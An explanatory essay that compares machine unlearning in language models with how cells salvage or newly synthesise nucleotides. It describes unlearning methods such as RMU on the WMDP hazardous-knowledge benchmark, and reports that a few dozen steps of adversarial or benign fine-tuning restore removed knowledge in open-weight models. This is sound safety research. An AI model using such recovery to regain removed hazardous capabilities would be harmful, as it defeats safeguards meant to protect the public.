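# Salvage and de novo synthesis as a model for the recovery of unlearned capabilities

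## Unlearning a capability and seeing it return

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses a chosen piece of knowledge or a capability while keeping the rest. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. Most of the early work addressed a legal problem. European data protection law lets people demand that a company erase their data, but the company may already have trained a model on it. People now also want to remove text from copyrighted novels, hidden triggers that an attacker planted in the training data, and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

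Current unlearning methods can usually stop a model from giving the unwanted answers, but a little further training, sometimes on text unrelated to the removed material, often brings the answers back. We can compare this recovery to how cells make nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), either by salvage, which recycles leftover parts, or by de novo synthesis, which starts from simple molecules. Similarly, a model might rebuild a capability from parts it still contains, or it might have to learn the capability again from nothing.

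### Weights, training and representations

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and a large language model has billions of them. The model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for every possible next token.

Training sets the model's weights, which start out random and so produce random predictions. The training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and computes a loss. This is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The program then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would rise or fall with a small change in each weight,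 and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This is one step of gradient descent, and developers of large models repeat it over trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning uses the same procedure but starts from trained weights and runs on a much smaller set of examples, so it takes little compute.

Each layer between input and output produces a list of numbers called activations. The pattern of these activations is the network's internal representation of the input, and later layers use only that representation. Training on a document about Paris changes many weights slightly, and the network uses the same weights for documents about Rome and for English grammar. What it learned from the document therefore can't be deleted like a row in a database.

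### The model that never saw the data

Unlearning usually uses two sets of examples. The forget set holds the examples whose influence researchers want to remove, and the retain set holds those on which performance should stay the same. In the classical version of the problem, the two sets make up the whole training set, and the perfect solution is to train a new model from random weights on the retain set alone. Papers call this the retrained, gold or oracle model. When researchers also give it the same further training as the unlearned model, it becomes a never-trained control that they can compare with the unlearned model throughout that training.

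Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out the formal definition. Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the examples), so a training set yields a probability distribution over finished models rather than one model. Unlearning is exact if the distribution of unlearned models equals the distribution of models trained on the retain set. It is approximate if the two distributions are close. One common measure of closeness borrows two small numbers, ε and δ, from the theory of data privacy and requires that, for any set of possible outcomes,

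Pr[unlearned model falls in the set] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model falls in the set] + δ,

and that the same hold with the two models exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, no test can tell the procedures apart. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome can be more than about 10.5 percent likelier under one procedure than under the other.

A model that has unlearned the forget set need not fail on it, because a model can be right about examples it never saw. Triantafillou and colleagues use the example of a photograph of a cat labeled "chair". A network will answer "chair" only if it trained on that photograph, so unlearning it should change the answer. Unlearning a correctly labeled photograph of a cat should change almost nothing, because a network that had never seen it would call it a cat anyway. Failure on the forget set also doesn't prove that unlearning worked. Yoon and colleagues point out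 that a model can score zero there by refusing every question about the forget set and still behave quite unlike the retrained model.

The standard is hard to meet. Retraining a language model such as Meta's Llama often costs millions of dollars, according to *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026), and each new deletion request would require another run. Outside researchers also often lack the original training data, and even a developer that has it would need to find every relevant document among trillions of tokens.

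Researchers who want a control that was never trained on the knowledge to be unlearned therefore tend to build a small one. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a model of 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a matching model on the English alone. Another solution is to invent the knowledge. *TOFU* (2024) is a benchmark of questions about 200 fictional authors, whom an ordinary language model learns about through fine-tuning. Since the original model was not trained on anything about these authors, the control requires only a second fine-tuning run with some of them left out.

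### What the methods optimize

Everyone else has to use approximate methods, which fine-tune the trained model with a new loss and differ mainly in what that loss rewards on the forget set.

Gradient ascent simply runs training backwards. It changes the sign of the loss on the forget set, so that each step makes the correct answers less probable. The cross-entropy has no upper limit, however: as the probability of the right token approaches zero, the loss goes to infinity, and there is always more to gain by pushing further. Since the weights in question also do other work, the whole model can collapse. Gradient difference adds a counterweight:

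L = −L_forget + L_retain

Both terms are ordinary cross-entropy losses. The forget term makes the removed answers less likely, and the retain term is meant to preserve everything else. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a form that weights the two terms with a coefficient, where 1 gives plain training on the retain set, 0 gives pure gradient ascent and 0.5 gives the standard method. A variant that readjusts the coefficient during training kept 40 percent more of the model's general usefulness on TOFU than the standard method, with about the same forgetting. Many of the experiments use negative preference optimization (NPO), which is closely related to gradient ascent.

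Output matching replaces "make the right answer unlikely" with a definite target. The usual tool is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, which is zero when they agree. In the version that Lee and colleagues call MaxEnt, the loss is

L = L_uniform + L_retain

where L_uniform is the KL divergence between the model's output on the forget set and a uniform distribution. The lowest possible value comes when the model treats every next token as equally likely, which is as uninformative as an output can be. Matching can also protect what should stay. TOFU includes a method that performs gradient ascent on the forget set while penalizing any KL divergence from the original model's predictions on the retain set.

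Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, leaves the outputs alone and scrambles the activations. It comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The method keeps a frozen copy of the original model, chooses one layer, and draws a random direction **u** that stays fixed throughout. Writing h(t) for the activations at that layer on token t, the two losses are

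L_forget = average over forget tokens of ‖h_updated(t) − c·**u**‖²

L_retain = average over retain tokens of ‖h_updated(t) − h_frozen(t)‖²

and the total is L_forget + α·L_retain, where c sets how large the misdirected activations should be and α how strongly to protect the rest. On hazardous text, then, the chosen layer learns to emit much the same large and meaningless vector whatever the sentence, and the later layers can make little of it. On other text it goes on emitting what it did before.

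RMU worked as intended on its designers' tests. The language model Zephyr-7B fell from 63.7 to 31.2 percent on the biology questions and from 44.0 to 28.2 percent on the cybersecurity questions, where guessing gives 25 percent. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent. As an unwanted side effect, scores on introductory virology and computer security also dropped sharply. RMU updates the weights of only three layers, so every other layer of the "unlearned" model is identical to the original. It worked better with general Wikipedia text as the retain set than with harmless biology papers, because text too close to the forget set risked teaching the removed knowledge back during unlearning.

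None of these losses compares the model with the never-trained control. They score the model's outputs, or one layer's activations, on a sample of text. A model can reach a low loss while its weights still hold most of what it learned from the forget set, and the loss alone doesn't show whether this has happened.

### Examples, facts and skills

The definition of exact unlearning works well when the target is a list of training examples, such as one person's photographs. The training set without them is known, so the ideal result is well defined even if computing it is impractical. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues chose to study small image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted* because the forget set was a definite list and retraining was feasible.

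A fact is harder to define as a target for unlearning. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that has unlearned that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. The training data doesn't determine the answer, so someone has to decide. The fact also appears in so many documents that a model retrained without one of them would still give the right answer. For such cases, Triantafillou and colleagues propose a different reference, a model trained without any example of the concept, of which the forget set is only a sample. They reserve "unlearning" for this broader goal and call the removal of given examples "untraining". The definition is sensible, but it requires finding every example of the concept, which they concede may be impossible in practice.

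Even that repair can fail for skills. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude general abilities, such as detecting edges in an image, because these may arise from many different training examples, with no natural subset responsible for them. A skill can also remain after a model forgets all the examples that taught it. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model that trained on unauthorized worked solutions to mathematics problems and, after unlearning, fails on every one of those problems. If it still reasons better about new problems than it would have without the solutions, they still influence it. Skills also overlap. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) lists as a limitation the difficulty of removing one skill while keeping another that depends heavily on it.

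Experimenters can avoid some of this difficulty by choosing the training data in advance. Lee and colleagues generated their own arithmetic problems, with multiplication and division as the forget set and addition and subtraction as the retain set. This boundary is about as sharp as one could hope for with a skill, though the ordinary web text in the training mix presumably also contained some multiplication. Large commercial models have no such boundary, and any claim about how fast a skill "should" return depends on which control the researchers chose.

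### What comes back

Relearning is further training after unlearning, during which the removed knowledge may return. How easily it returns matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and fine-tune. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed past results in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (March 2026) and found that dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning had consistently undone the best unlearning methods. Developers often report that their defenses withstand thousands of fine-tuning examples or more, but when other teams attack the same defenses, the best hold for several hundred steps.

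*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a memorized secret out of a model and then trained the model directly on the secret. The secret came back within one to three training steps, depending on which part of the network had been edited, while the unedited model needed two steps to reach the same level of confidence. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports rapid recovery on TOFU after unlearning by gradient ascent, by NPO and by training the model to say "I don't know". The retrained model resisted recovery better than any of the unlearned ones.

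All of that is relearning from the forget set itself. Unlearned answers can also return after training on data that contain none of them, which researchers call benign relearning. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took models that had unlearned Harry Potter trivia and fine-tuned them on *Lorem ipsum*, the dummy Latin used as placeholder text. The forgotten responses reappeared about as strongly as they did after fine-tuning on passages about Harry Potter. The researchers measured this recovery by overlap in wording with the original model's answers, so part of the rise could be a damaged model regaining its ordinary phrasing. Still, the effect has appeared often enough that *When Forgotten Facts Return* (October 2026) treats it as established for language models and looks for it in models that store facts as links between entities.

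Unlearned knowledge does not always return. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) presents JensUn++, an unlearning method after which the removed knowledge did not resurface when training continued on retained material. However, a model can pass this gentler test and still relearn the knowledge quickly when trained on the forget set.

*Lorem ipsum* contains no facts about Harry Potter, so any correct answer that returns after training on this Latin filler must draw on information already in the weights. Retraining on the forget set supplies the answers directly, and any competent network will learn them, even one that was never trained on them before. Recovery within fifty steps of this retraining is therefore hard to interpret on its own. Unlearning may have left most of the knowledge in place, or fifty steps may simply be enough for a network already trained on English to learn a few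 new facts. Distinguishing between these explanations requires measuring how long the never-trained control takes on the same data and, if the unlearned model is faster, identifying what it reuses from its weights.

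## How cells recycle nucleotides and how they build them from scratch

A nucleotide has three parts: a base, a sugar and one to three phosphate groups. The sugar is ribose in RNA and deoxyribose in DNA. The bases are rings of carbon and nitrogen atoms and fall into two families. Purines, such as adenine and guanine, have two fused rings, and pyrimidines (cytosine, thymine and uracil) have one. A base joined to a sugar without phosphate is a nucleoside.

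DNA and RNA are chains of nucleotides, but cells also use individual nucleotides. The best known is ATP (adenosine triphosphate), which powers much of the cell's chemistry by giving up phosphates. Biochemists measure the energy needed to make a nucleotide, including ATP itself, by the number of ATP molecules used.

Even a resting cell keeps breaking down and replacing its RNA, and a dividing cell must also copy all its DNA. De novo synthesis and salvage can both supply the nucleotides, and differ mainly in where the base comes from.

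### Ten steps to a purine

Purine synthesis starts with ribose-5-phosphate, a sugar that cells make from glucose. An enzyme transfers a linked pair of phosphates from ATP onto it, producing phosphoribosyl pyrophosphate (PRPP). Biochemists call PRPP an activated ribose because the pair comes off easily, so a nitrogen atom can take its place. Lane and Fan (2015), in *Regulation of mammalian nucleotide metabolism and biosynthesis*, calculate that cells use three ATP to make PRPP from glucose, counting each phosphate released as one ATP.

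The de novo pathway then builds the base directly on the sugar, a few atoms at a time. Ten reactions lead to inosine monophosphate (IMP), the first compound with a complete purine ring.

| Step | What happens | ATP used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A nitrogen from the amino acid glutamine replaces the pair of phosphates on PRPP | 0 |
| 2 | The amino acid glycine adds two carbons and a nitrogen | 1 |
| 3 | A formyl group adds a carbon | 0 |
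| 4 | A second glutamine adds a nitrogen | 1 |
| 5 | The first ring closes | 1 |
| 6 | Carbon dioxide adds a carbon | 0 |
| 7 | The amino acid aspartate joins on through its nitrogen | 1 |
| 8 | The rest of the aspartate leaves, and its nitrogen stays | 0 |
| 9 | A second formyl group adds a carbon | 0 |
| 10 | The second ring closes, giving IMP | 0 |

The finished ring system gets its five carbons and four nitrogens from five kinds of molecule. Tetrahydrofolate, a carrier made from the vitamin folate, delivers the two formyl groups. If it runs out, the pathway stops at step 3, an effect that several anticancer drugs rely on.

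*Purine Nucleotide Alterations in Tumoral Cell Lines Maintained with Physiological Levels* reports that making one IMP from PRPP takes four ATP, two glutamines, two formyl groups, and one molecule each of glycine, aspartate and carbon dioxide. Six enzymes carry out the ten steps, because some catalyze two or three. The enzymes can cluster near the mitochondria, which supply much of the cell's ATP. Being close together may matter most at the start of the pathway, since the product of step 1 has a half-life of only 38 seconds at body temperature.

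Making one IMP uses seven ATP, including the three used to make PRPP. Converting IMP into AMP or GMP, the adenine and guanine nucleotides with one phosphate, takes one more, and adding the other two phosphates brings the total to ten. Lane and Fan estimate that making the nucleotides for one round of DNA replication uses around 60 billion molecules of ATP, and that RNA may need ten times as much. However, they also cite arguments that building large molecules accounts for only a small part of a cell's total ATP use.

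### One step from a leftover base

The base in IMP is hypoxanthine. Cells release it when they break down purine nucleotides, and some of it circulates in the blood. The enzyme hypoxanthine-guanine phosphoribosyltransferase, or HGPRT, can put it straight back to use:

hypoxanthine + PRPP → IMP + pyrophosphate

The whole base replaces the pair of phosphates on PRPP, which leave as pyrophosphate. HGPRT also joins guanine to PRPP to make GMP, and a related enzyme, APRT, does the same with adenine to make AMP.

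This reaction uses no ATP beyond what went into PRPP. By Lane and Fan's figures, salvaging an IMP takes three ATP and building one from scratch takes seven. Salvage saves more ATP for AMP and GMP, which each take three to salvage and eight to build, because it skips the conversion from IMP. The cell also keeps the glutamine, glycine, aspartate and formyl groups that de novo synthesis would use.

Salvage depends on a supply of PRPP. In *Significance and amplification methods of the purine salvage pathway*, Sekine, Fujiwara and colleagues (2024) added hypoxanthine to human neurons grown from stem cells, and the cells' PRPP fell sharply. When the researchers also supplied raw materials for making PRPP, the neurons took up more hypoxanthine.

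Hypoxanthine that escapes salvage usually ends as waste. The enzyme xanthine oxidoreductase oxidizes it in two steps to uric acid, which humans excrete in urine. No human enzyme breaks the ring down, so none of its atoms return to the de novo pathway.

De novo synthesis of pyrimidines is similar, but the cell makes the ring first and attaches it to PRPP afterwards, reaching uridine monophosphate (UMP) in six steps. Aspartate supplies three of the ring's four carbons and one of its two nitrogens. Glutamine supplies the other nitrogen, and carbon dioxide supplies the last carbon. Lane and Fan report that making UMP uses four ATP, although the amounts they list, three for PRPP and two for the ring, add up to five.

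MacVicar (2025) explains in *High tide or low tide* that mammalian cells can't reuse free pyrimidine bases in this way and need the nucleoside, which still has its sugar attached. An enzyme then adds a phosphate from ATP to the nucleoside uridine. This makes UMP using one ATP and no PRPP.

### How salvage holds back new synthesis

PRPP has several uses, so making it doesn't commit a cell to making purines. The cell commits at step 1 of the table, which the enzyme PRPP amidotransferase (PPAT) catalyzes. High levels of AMP, GMP and IMP slow this enzyme, and high levels of PRPP speed it up. The pathway's products therefore limit their own production, which is called feedback inhibition.

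AMP inhibits PPAT in the same way whether the cell salvaged it or built it from scratch. Fasullo and Endres (2015), in *Nucleotide Salvage Deficiencies, DNA Damage and Neurodegeneration*, point out that HGPRT restrains de novo synthesis both by producing nucleotides that inhibit PPAT and by using up the PRPP that would activate PPAT. A cell with plenty of hypoxanthine therefore makes few new purines, even without a separate signal to stop.

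Most of the evidence for this came from bacteria. Witus, Kober and colleagues (2026) report in *Metabolite glues as a means of purine sensing and chemotherapeutic response* that in human cells the inhibition needs a second protein, NUDT5. They determined the structure of the two proteins bound together and found an AMP molecule between them, holding the tail of NUDT5 inside the part of PPAT where the reaction takes place. On its own, AMP blocked PPAT only at concentrations well above those in cells, but it was about 50 times as potent with NUDT5 present. PRPP binds at the same spot and separates the two proteins unless AMP holds them together.

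The team then tested whether salvage supplies the AMP in living cells. Methotrexate cuts off the supply of formyl groups, which raises PRPP and lowers AMP. In cells treated with the drug, the two proteins separated. Adding hypoxanthine, which HGPRT converts into IMP and cells then convert into AMP and GMP, prevented the separation completely.

In another experiment, they gave cells hypoxanthine together with glutamine containing a heavy form of nitrogen. Normal cells put little of the heavy nitrogen into purines, as expected if salvage had switched the de novo pathway off. Cells without NUDT5 put in much more, and so did cells in which the researchers had altered only the two amino acids that touch AMP. All the cells had about the same total amount of purine, so a shortage can't explain the extra synthesis. *Uridine-sensitized screening identifies demethoxy-coenzyme Q and NUDT5 as regulators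 of nucleotide synthesis* had already reported that NUDT5 binds PPAT, and that this keeps cells from making too much purine at the expense of pyrimidines.

### Telling the routes apart

IMP molecules are normally identical however the cell made them, so researchers use isotope tracing to find out which route the cell used, as with the heavy nitrogen in the last experiment. They feed cells a nutrient in which heavier, non-radioactive atoms replace some of the ordinary ones, wait, and weigh the resulting nucleotides in a mass spectrometer.

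Salvage reuses a whole base, while de novo synthesis assembles one from pieces, so isotope labels can distinguish the two routes by weight. Sekine and colleagues gave neurons hypoxanthine in which all four nitrogens were heavy, which makes any ATP salvaged from it four mass units heavier than normal. They gave other neurons formate with heavy carbon. Formate supplies the formyl groups for de novo synthesis, so purines made that way are one or two units heavier. The hypoxanthine label appeared in ATP within five minutes, while the formate label stayed low and didn't clearly increase.

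*Identification of picornavirus proteins that inhibit de novo nucleotide synthesis during infection* explains that labeled glucose is a poor choice for telling salvage from de novo synthesis, because cells turn it into the ribose of every nucleotide and both routes then yield products five mass units heavier. Labeled glutamine avoids this problem because it labels only the base. Even so, a cell can build a labeled purine, break it down and salvage the base, and the label alone doesn't show that this happened.

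An older method tests whether cells can live on salvage alone by growing them in HAT medium, which contains hypoxanthine, aminopterin and thymidine. Aminopterin resembles folate and inhibits the enzyme that regenerates the formyl carrier (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026, *Nucleotide Metabolism in Health and Disease*). This stops de novo synthesis of purine and thymine nucleotides, both of which need the carrier. Cells can then survive only by salvaging the hypoxanthine and thymidine in the medium. This requires both HGPRT and thymidine kinase, the enzyme that adds a phosphate to thymidine, so mutants lacking either enzyme die.

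Georges Köhler and César Milstein used HAT medium in 1975 to make the first monoclonal antibodies. They fused antibody-producing mouse spleen cells with tumor cells that lacked HGPRT. The unfused tumor cells died in the medium, and the unfused spleen cells soon died out, as they normally do in culture. The fused cells survived because they had HGPRT from the spleen cells and could divide indefinitely like the tumor cells.

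Biologists can also select for cells that can't salvage, using the drug 6-thioguanine, which is harmless until HGPRT turns it into a toxic nucleotide. *Nucleoside salvage and resistance to antimetabolite anticancer agents* (Fox, Boyle and Kinsella, 1991) lists mutations in the HGPRT gene among the ways tumor cells become resistant to the drug. Survival tests of either kind show whether a cell has a working salvage route, but not how much of its nucleotide supply normally comes from salvage.

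### When HGPRT is missing

About one baby in 380,000 is born with Lesch–Nyhan disease, in which mutations leave the body with little or no working HGPRT. Fasullo and Endres count more than 300 disease-causing variants of the gene, which is on the X chromosome. Patients produce too much uric acid, which leads to gout and kidney failure. They also have severe problems with movement and cognition, and many injure themselves, typically by biting. People who retain some HGPRT activity tend to have milder neurological symptoms, but they still produce too much uric acid.

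The feedback on PPAT explains the surplus. Without HGPRT, cells break down hypoxanthine and guanine instead of recycling them, so less IMP and GMP forms to inhibit PPAT, and unused PRPP builds up and activates it. De novo synthesis speeds up, and the extra purines eventually become uric acid too.

High uric acid alone doesn't prove that de novo synthesis has sped up, since unrecycled bases would raise it even if synthesis stayed constant. Better evidence came in the 1960s, when physicians gave patients labeled glycine, which enters purines only through the de novo route. The label appeared in the patients' uric acid far faster than in healthy people's.

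The extra synthesis doesn't make the patients well. The drug allopurinol lowers uric acid by blocking the enzyme that makes it, but the neurological symptoms remain. Patients have abnormally few nerve endings that release dopamine, a signaling chemical involved in movement. One hypothesis is that neurons without HGPRT run short of GTP, the triphosphate of guanine, from which they make a molecule needed to produce dopamine. Fasullo and Endres treat this as unproven and mention other hypotheses, including a toxic effect of hypoxanthine itself.

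### Where only one route exists

Most cells can both salvage purines and build them from scratch. *Phase separation of the PRPP amidotransferase into dynamic condensates*, a study of yeast, describes each pathway as a fail-safe for the other. But mature human red blood cells have no de novo purine pathway and maintain their ATP entirely by salvage, as Sekine and colleagues note. Mitochondria, which have their own DNA, can't build nucleotides from simple materials either. According to MacVicar, they import nucleosides and nucleotides from the rest of the cell and add any missing phosphates.

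The parasites that cause malaria, sleeping sickness and leishmaniasis can't make purines and must take them from their hosts. While inside red blood cells, the malaria parasite takes up hypoxanthine and converts it with its own version of HGPRT. But it builds pyrimidines de novo and can't salvage them. Evidently, if an organism has lost one route for one kind of nucleotide, we can infer little about which routes it has for the other.

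The human body can repeatedly regenerate methionine, an amino acid, but cannot make it from scratch. Cells attach methionine to adenosine, and the combined molecule donates a methyl group (one carbon and three hydrogens) to DNA, proteins or other targets. The rest of the molecule breaks down to homocysteine. An enzyme that needs vitamin B12 can turn homocysteine back into methionine by adding a methyl group.

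Plants and many bacteria build methionine from aspartate. Humans can't, because they have no way to make the homocysteine part from scratch, so all the homocysteine in the human body comes from methionine in food. Recycling lets the body reuse each molecule many times but doesn't add to the total. In the 1930s, Vincent du Vigneaud's group showed that rats, which share this limitation, could grow without methionine in their food if they received homocysteine in a stable form and a source of methyl groups.

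### Which route supplies which tissue

Reviews of purine metabolism disagree about which pathway supplies most purine nucleotides. Zhao and colleagues call de novo synthesis the main source, chiefly in the liver, and assign salvage to tissues such as the brain and bone marrow. *The Intersection of Purine and Mitochondrial Metabolism in Cancer* states that salvage normally generates most of the purine pool. Textbooks often resolve the disagreement by cell type, with de novo synthesis in dividing cells and salvage in mature ones. Lane and Fan likewise write that most proliferating cells rely on de novo synthesis.

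Some of the disagreement comes from different measurements. Fox and colleagues report that leukemic cells have 20 times as much salvage as de novo activity, even though they divide quickly. But much of the older work they review measured enzymes in ground-up tissue. Such tests show what an enzyme can do with plenty of raw material, and a living cell may supply far less.

*De novo and salvage purine synthesis pathways across tissues and tumors* (2024) used isotope tracing in living mice and found that salvage and de novo synthesis contributed comparable amounts to the purine supply in tumors, contrary to the usual view that tumors make most of their purines from scratch. Extra nucleotides in the diet made the tumors grow faster, and blocking salvage slowed their growth. Among normal tissues, the kidney salvaged the most, according to *Tumor growth fueled by nucleotide salvage*, a press release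 from Children's Medical Center Research Institute at UT Southwestern, where the researchers work.

The mice salvaged adenine and inosine (hypoxanthine with its sugar) most effectively. They broke hypoxanthine down quickly and salvaged little of it, which seems to contradict the results from human neurons. Both findings may be right, because hypoxanthine lasts in human brain tissue, where Sekine and colleagues found no xanthine oxidoreductase, while in a whole animal the liver and other organs break it down.

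The same team also measured HGPRT activity in red blood cells and found it tens of times lower in mice and rats than in humans, so people may salvage more than the mouse experiments suggest. But the neurons received hypoxanthine at 50 micromolar, while Fox and colleagues cite averages of around 1 micromolar in human blood, so cells might salvage much less in the body than they did in culture.

Human tumors also use both purine routes. *Patient-derived organotypic tissue cultures as a platform to evaluate metabolic reprogramming* traced labeled glucose and glutamine through living slices of cancerous and normal breast tissue from six patients. Every sample both made purines from scratch and salvaged them. The cancer tissue made more labeled ATP than the normal tissue, which the study attributes to greater de novo synthesis.

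A cell's maturity seems to affect how it makes pyrimidines more than its growth does. *Nitrogen metabolism profiling reveals cell state-specific pyrimidine synthesis pathway choice* (Savani, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared astrocytes, a mature type of brain cell, with stem-like cells from a human brain tumor. The astrocytes made their UMP almost entirely from uridine, while the tumor cells made most of theirs from glutamine. The demands of growth can't explain this difference, because the astrocytes divided faster.

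Healthy neural stem cells built pyrimidines as actively as the tumor cells did, so cancer doesn't explain the pattern either. To rule out genetic differences, the researchers reprogrammed human skin cells into an embryo-like state and grew neural progenitors and then neurons from them. The progenitors favored de novo synthesis, while the original skin cells and the neurons mostly salvaged. Labeled nutrients infused into mice revealed much more de novo synthesis in transplanted human gliomas (a type of brain tumor) and fetal brains than in adult brains. Living tissue from human surgery showed the same pattern. Salvage was similarly active in glioma and normal brain.

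The astrocytes still had their de novo pathway. When the researchers removed uridine, signs of new pyrimidine synthesis appeared within three hours. When they restored it, the signs faded within 30 minutes. Levels of the de novo enzymes hardly changed. Even blood platelets, which have no nucleus and so can't switch on genes, responded to the loss of uridine. The team traced the response to a phosphate group that cells attach to CAD, the enzyme that carries out the first three steps of the pathway. Levels of UTP, the end product that inhibits CAD, had not yet fallen when synthesis began, so this control is separate from ordinary feedback inhibition.

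### When a drug blocks de novo synthesis

Many cancer drugs block de novo synthesis to starve tumors of nucleotides, but tumors can get around them through salvage. Fox and colleagues cite measurements in which salvage activity rose after treatment with such drugs. One likely reason is that a blocked de novo pathway no longer uses up PRPP, which leaves more for HGPRT.

Kinsella tested human cell lines that shared a common origin but ranged from normal to aggressively cancerous. The more cancerous lines were more resistant to both methotrexate and PALA, a drug that blocks the pyrimidine pathway at CAD. Kinsella then repeated the test in serum that had been dialyzed to remove small molecules, including nucleosides and bases. In this serum, the cancerous line was no more resistant than a line that was immortal but not cancerous. Adding hypoxanthine restored the difference for methotrexate, and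 adding uridine restored it for PALA. Extra copies of the genes for the enzymes that these drugs attack are a common cause of resistance, but none of the lines had them, so the difference apparently came from the nutrients in the serum.

PALA and brequinar, which blocks a later step in the pyrimidine pathway, did well in early laboratory studies but failed against cancer in patients. *Re-Discovery of Pyrimidine Salvage as Target in Cancer Therapy* (Walter and Herr, 2022) gives salvage as one of the main reasons, since human blood carries 5 to 20 micromolar uridine that cells can salvage. Doctors tried adding dipyridamole, which keeps nucleosides such as uridine from entering cells, but it binds to a protein in blood, and too little of it reached its target.

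Salvage can also help tumors withstand treatments that don't target nucleotide synthesis. *Purine salvage promotes treatment resistance in H3K27M-mutant diffuse midline glioma* links it to resistance in a brain tumor that doctors treat with radiation. Faulty mitochondria also shift cells toward salvage. *Electron transport chain inhibition increases cellular dependence on purine transport and salvage* found less de novo purine synthesis and more salvage both in cells from patients with mitochondrial diseases and in cancer cells with blocked respiration.

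Salvage doesn't always make up for the loss of de novo synthesis. When Savani and colleagues blocked de novo pyrimidine synthesis in neural progenitors, the cells lost some of their ability to renew themselves. Uridine didn't fully restore that ability, either at 3 micromolar, which the researchers took as the normal level, or at 100 micromolar.

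## What the comparison predicts about unlearned capabilities

To compare unlearning with nucleotide synthesis, we need a counterpart in the network for each part of the cell's chemistry.

| In the cell | In the network |
|---|---|
| Product: a nucleotide such as IMP | The removed answer or skill, as it appears in the output |
| Precursor for salvage: a leftover base such as hypoxanthine | A partial trace of the removed material in the weights |
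| Raw materials for de novo synthesis: glycine, glutamine, carbon dioxide and others | Training examples that contain the removed material |
| Energy cost: ATP used per nucleotide | Training steps needed to reach a given accuracy |
| Blocked pathway: an intact enzyme with an inhibitor bound to it | A blocked capability, whole in the weights but missing from the output |
| PRPP, which both routes use | General knowledge, such as English, that helps a network learn any new fact |

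The comparison is weakest for the precursor. Hypoxanthine is a specific molecule that biochemists can measure, but nobody can list in advance what remains of a partly unlearned fact. For example, a model might still represent a fictional author as a novelist after losing the titles of her books.

PRPP has a row in the table because general knowledge is easily mistaken for a trace. Only what the network learned from the removed material itself counts as a trace.

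### Three routes back

An unlearned capability can return because it is still intact and further training removes what was blocking it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, constructed such a case. They taught a language model the birthdays of invented people, training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98 percent right. They then froze those layers and ran gradient difference on the second half, using other invented people as the retain set. Accuracy fell to 35 percent on the forget set and stayed at 82 percent on the retain set. Because the first half was frozen, the birthdays must still have been there. When the researchers retrained the model on some of the forgotten birthdays, its accuracy on the others soon rose to 83 percent.

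The nearest match to a blocked network in a cell is an inhibited enzyme such as PPAT, which works again once its inhibitors come off, so the cell doesn't have to build a new one. But the cell still has to make the nucleotide, whereas the blocked network already contains the answer.

If unlearning destroyed part of the capability, training has to rebuild it from what is left, as in salvage. If nothing specific to the capability is left, the network must learn it again from data, as in de novo synthesis. One model could recover different facts by different routes, much as most cells use both salvage and de novo synthesis to make purines.

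In his 1885 book *Memory*, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described three existing accounts of human forgetting. In the first, newer memories cover older ones, which survive unchanged underneath. In the second, ideas gradually weaken until only a tendency to recreate them remains. In the third, complex ideas crumble, losing some of their parts and the connections between the rest. A covered memory resembles a blocked capability, and what remains of a crumbled memory resembles the leftovers that salvage uses.

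Ebbinghaus doubted that people could tell which of these accounts is right by examining their own memories, because the impressions they get are vague enough to fit any of them. Instead, he measured how much work it took to relearn something. This measure works whichever account is right, so it can't show which one is.

### How far the analogy can be trusted

Some analogies support exact predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) cites engineers who predict stresses in a twisted structure by measuring water flow through pipes, which works because the same equations describe both. Other analogies only make an idea worth investigating. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

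The philosopher Mary Hesse set three requirements for a scientific analogy. The two systems must have observable similarities, these shared features must be causally connected in the familiar system to the feature we hope to find in the new one, and the systems must not differ in any essential way. Paul Bartha's later account is less strict. The connection in the familiar system must be clear but need not be causal, and there must be no critical difference that would prevent the same connection in the new system.

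We know that salvage uses less ATP than de novo synthesis in cells because it skips steps. To apply this to a network, we have to suppose that traces in the network let training skip some of its work. That is plausible, but no known equation covers both ATP and training steps. Salvage saves 57 percent of the ATP needed to make an IMP molecule, but this gives us no reason to expect a 57 percent saving in a language model. We can therefore use the comparison to predict which model should recover faster, but not by how much.

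Cells and networks may also differ in a critical way. Cells have separate enzymes for the two routes, while a network relearns by gradient descent in every case. *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also argues that a capability isn't a separate module. An analogy can mislead researchers for years. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound, and searched the spectra for matching harmonic patterns. Quantum theory later gave an entirely different explanation.

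### Four predictions

If remaining traces of an unlearned capability reduce the training needed to recover it, an unlearned model should recover it faster than a control that was never trained on it. Deeb and Roger warn that relearning time alone has no reliable baseline.

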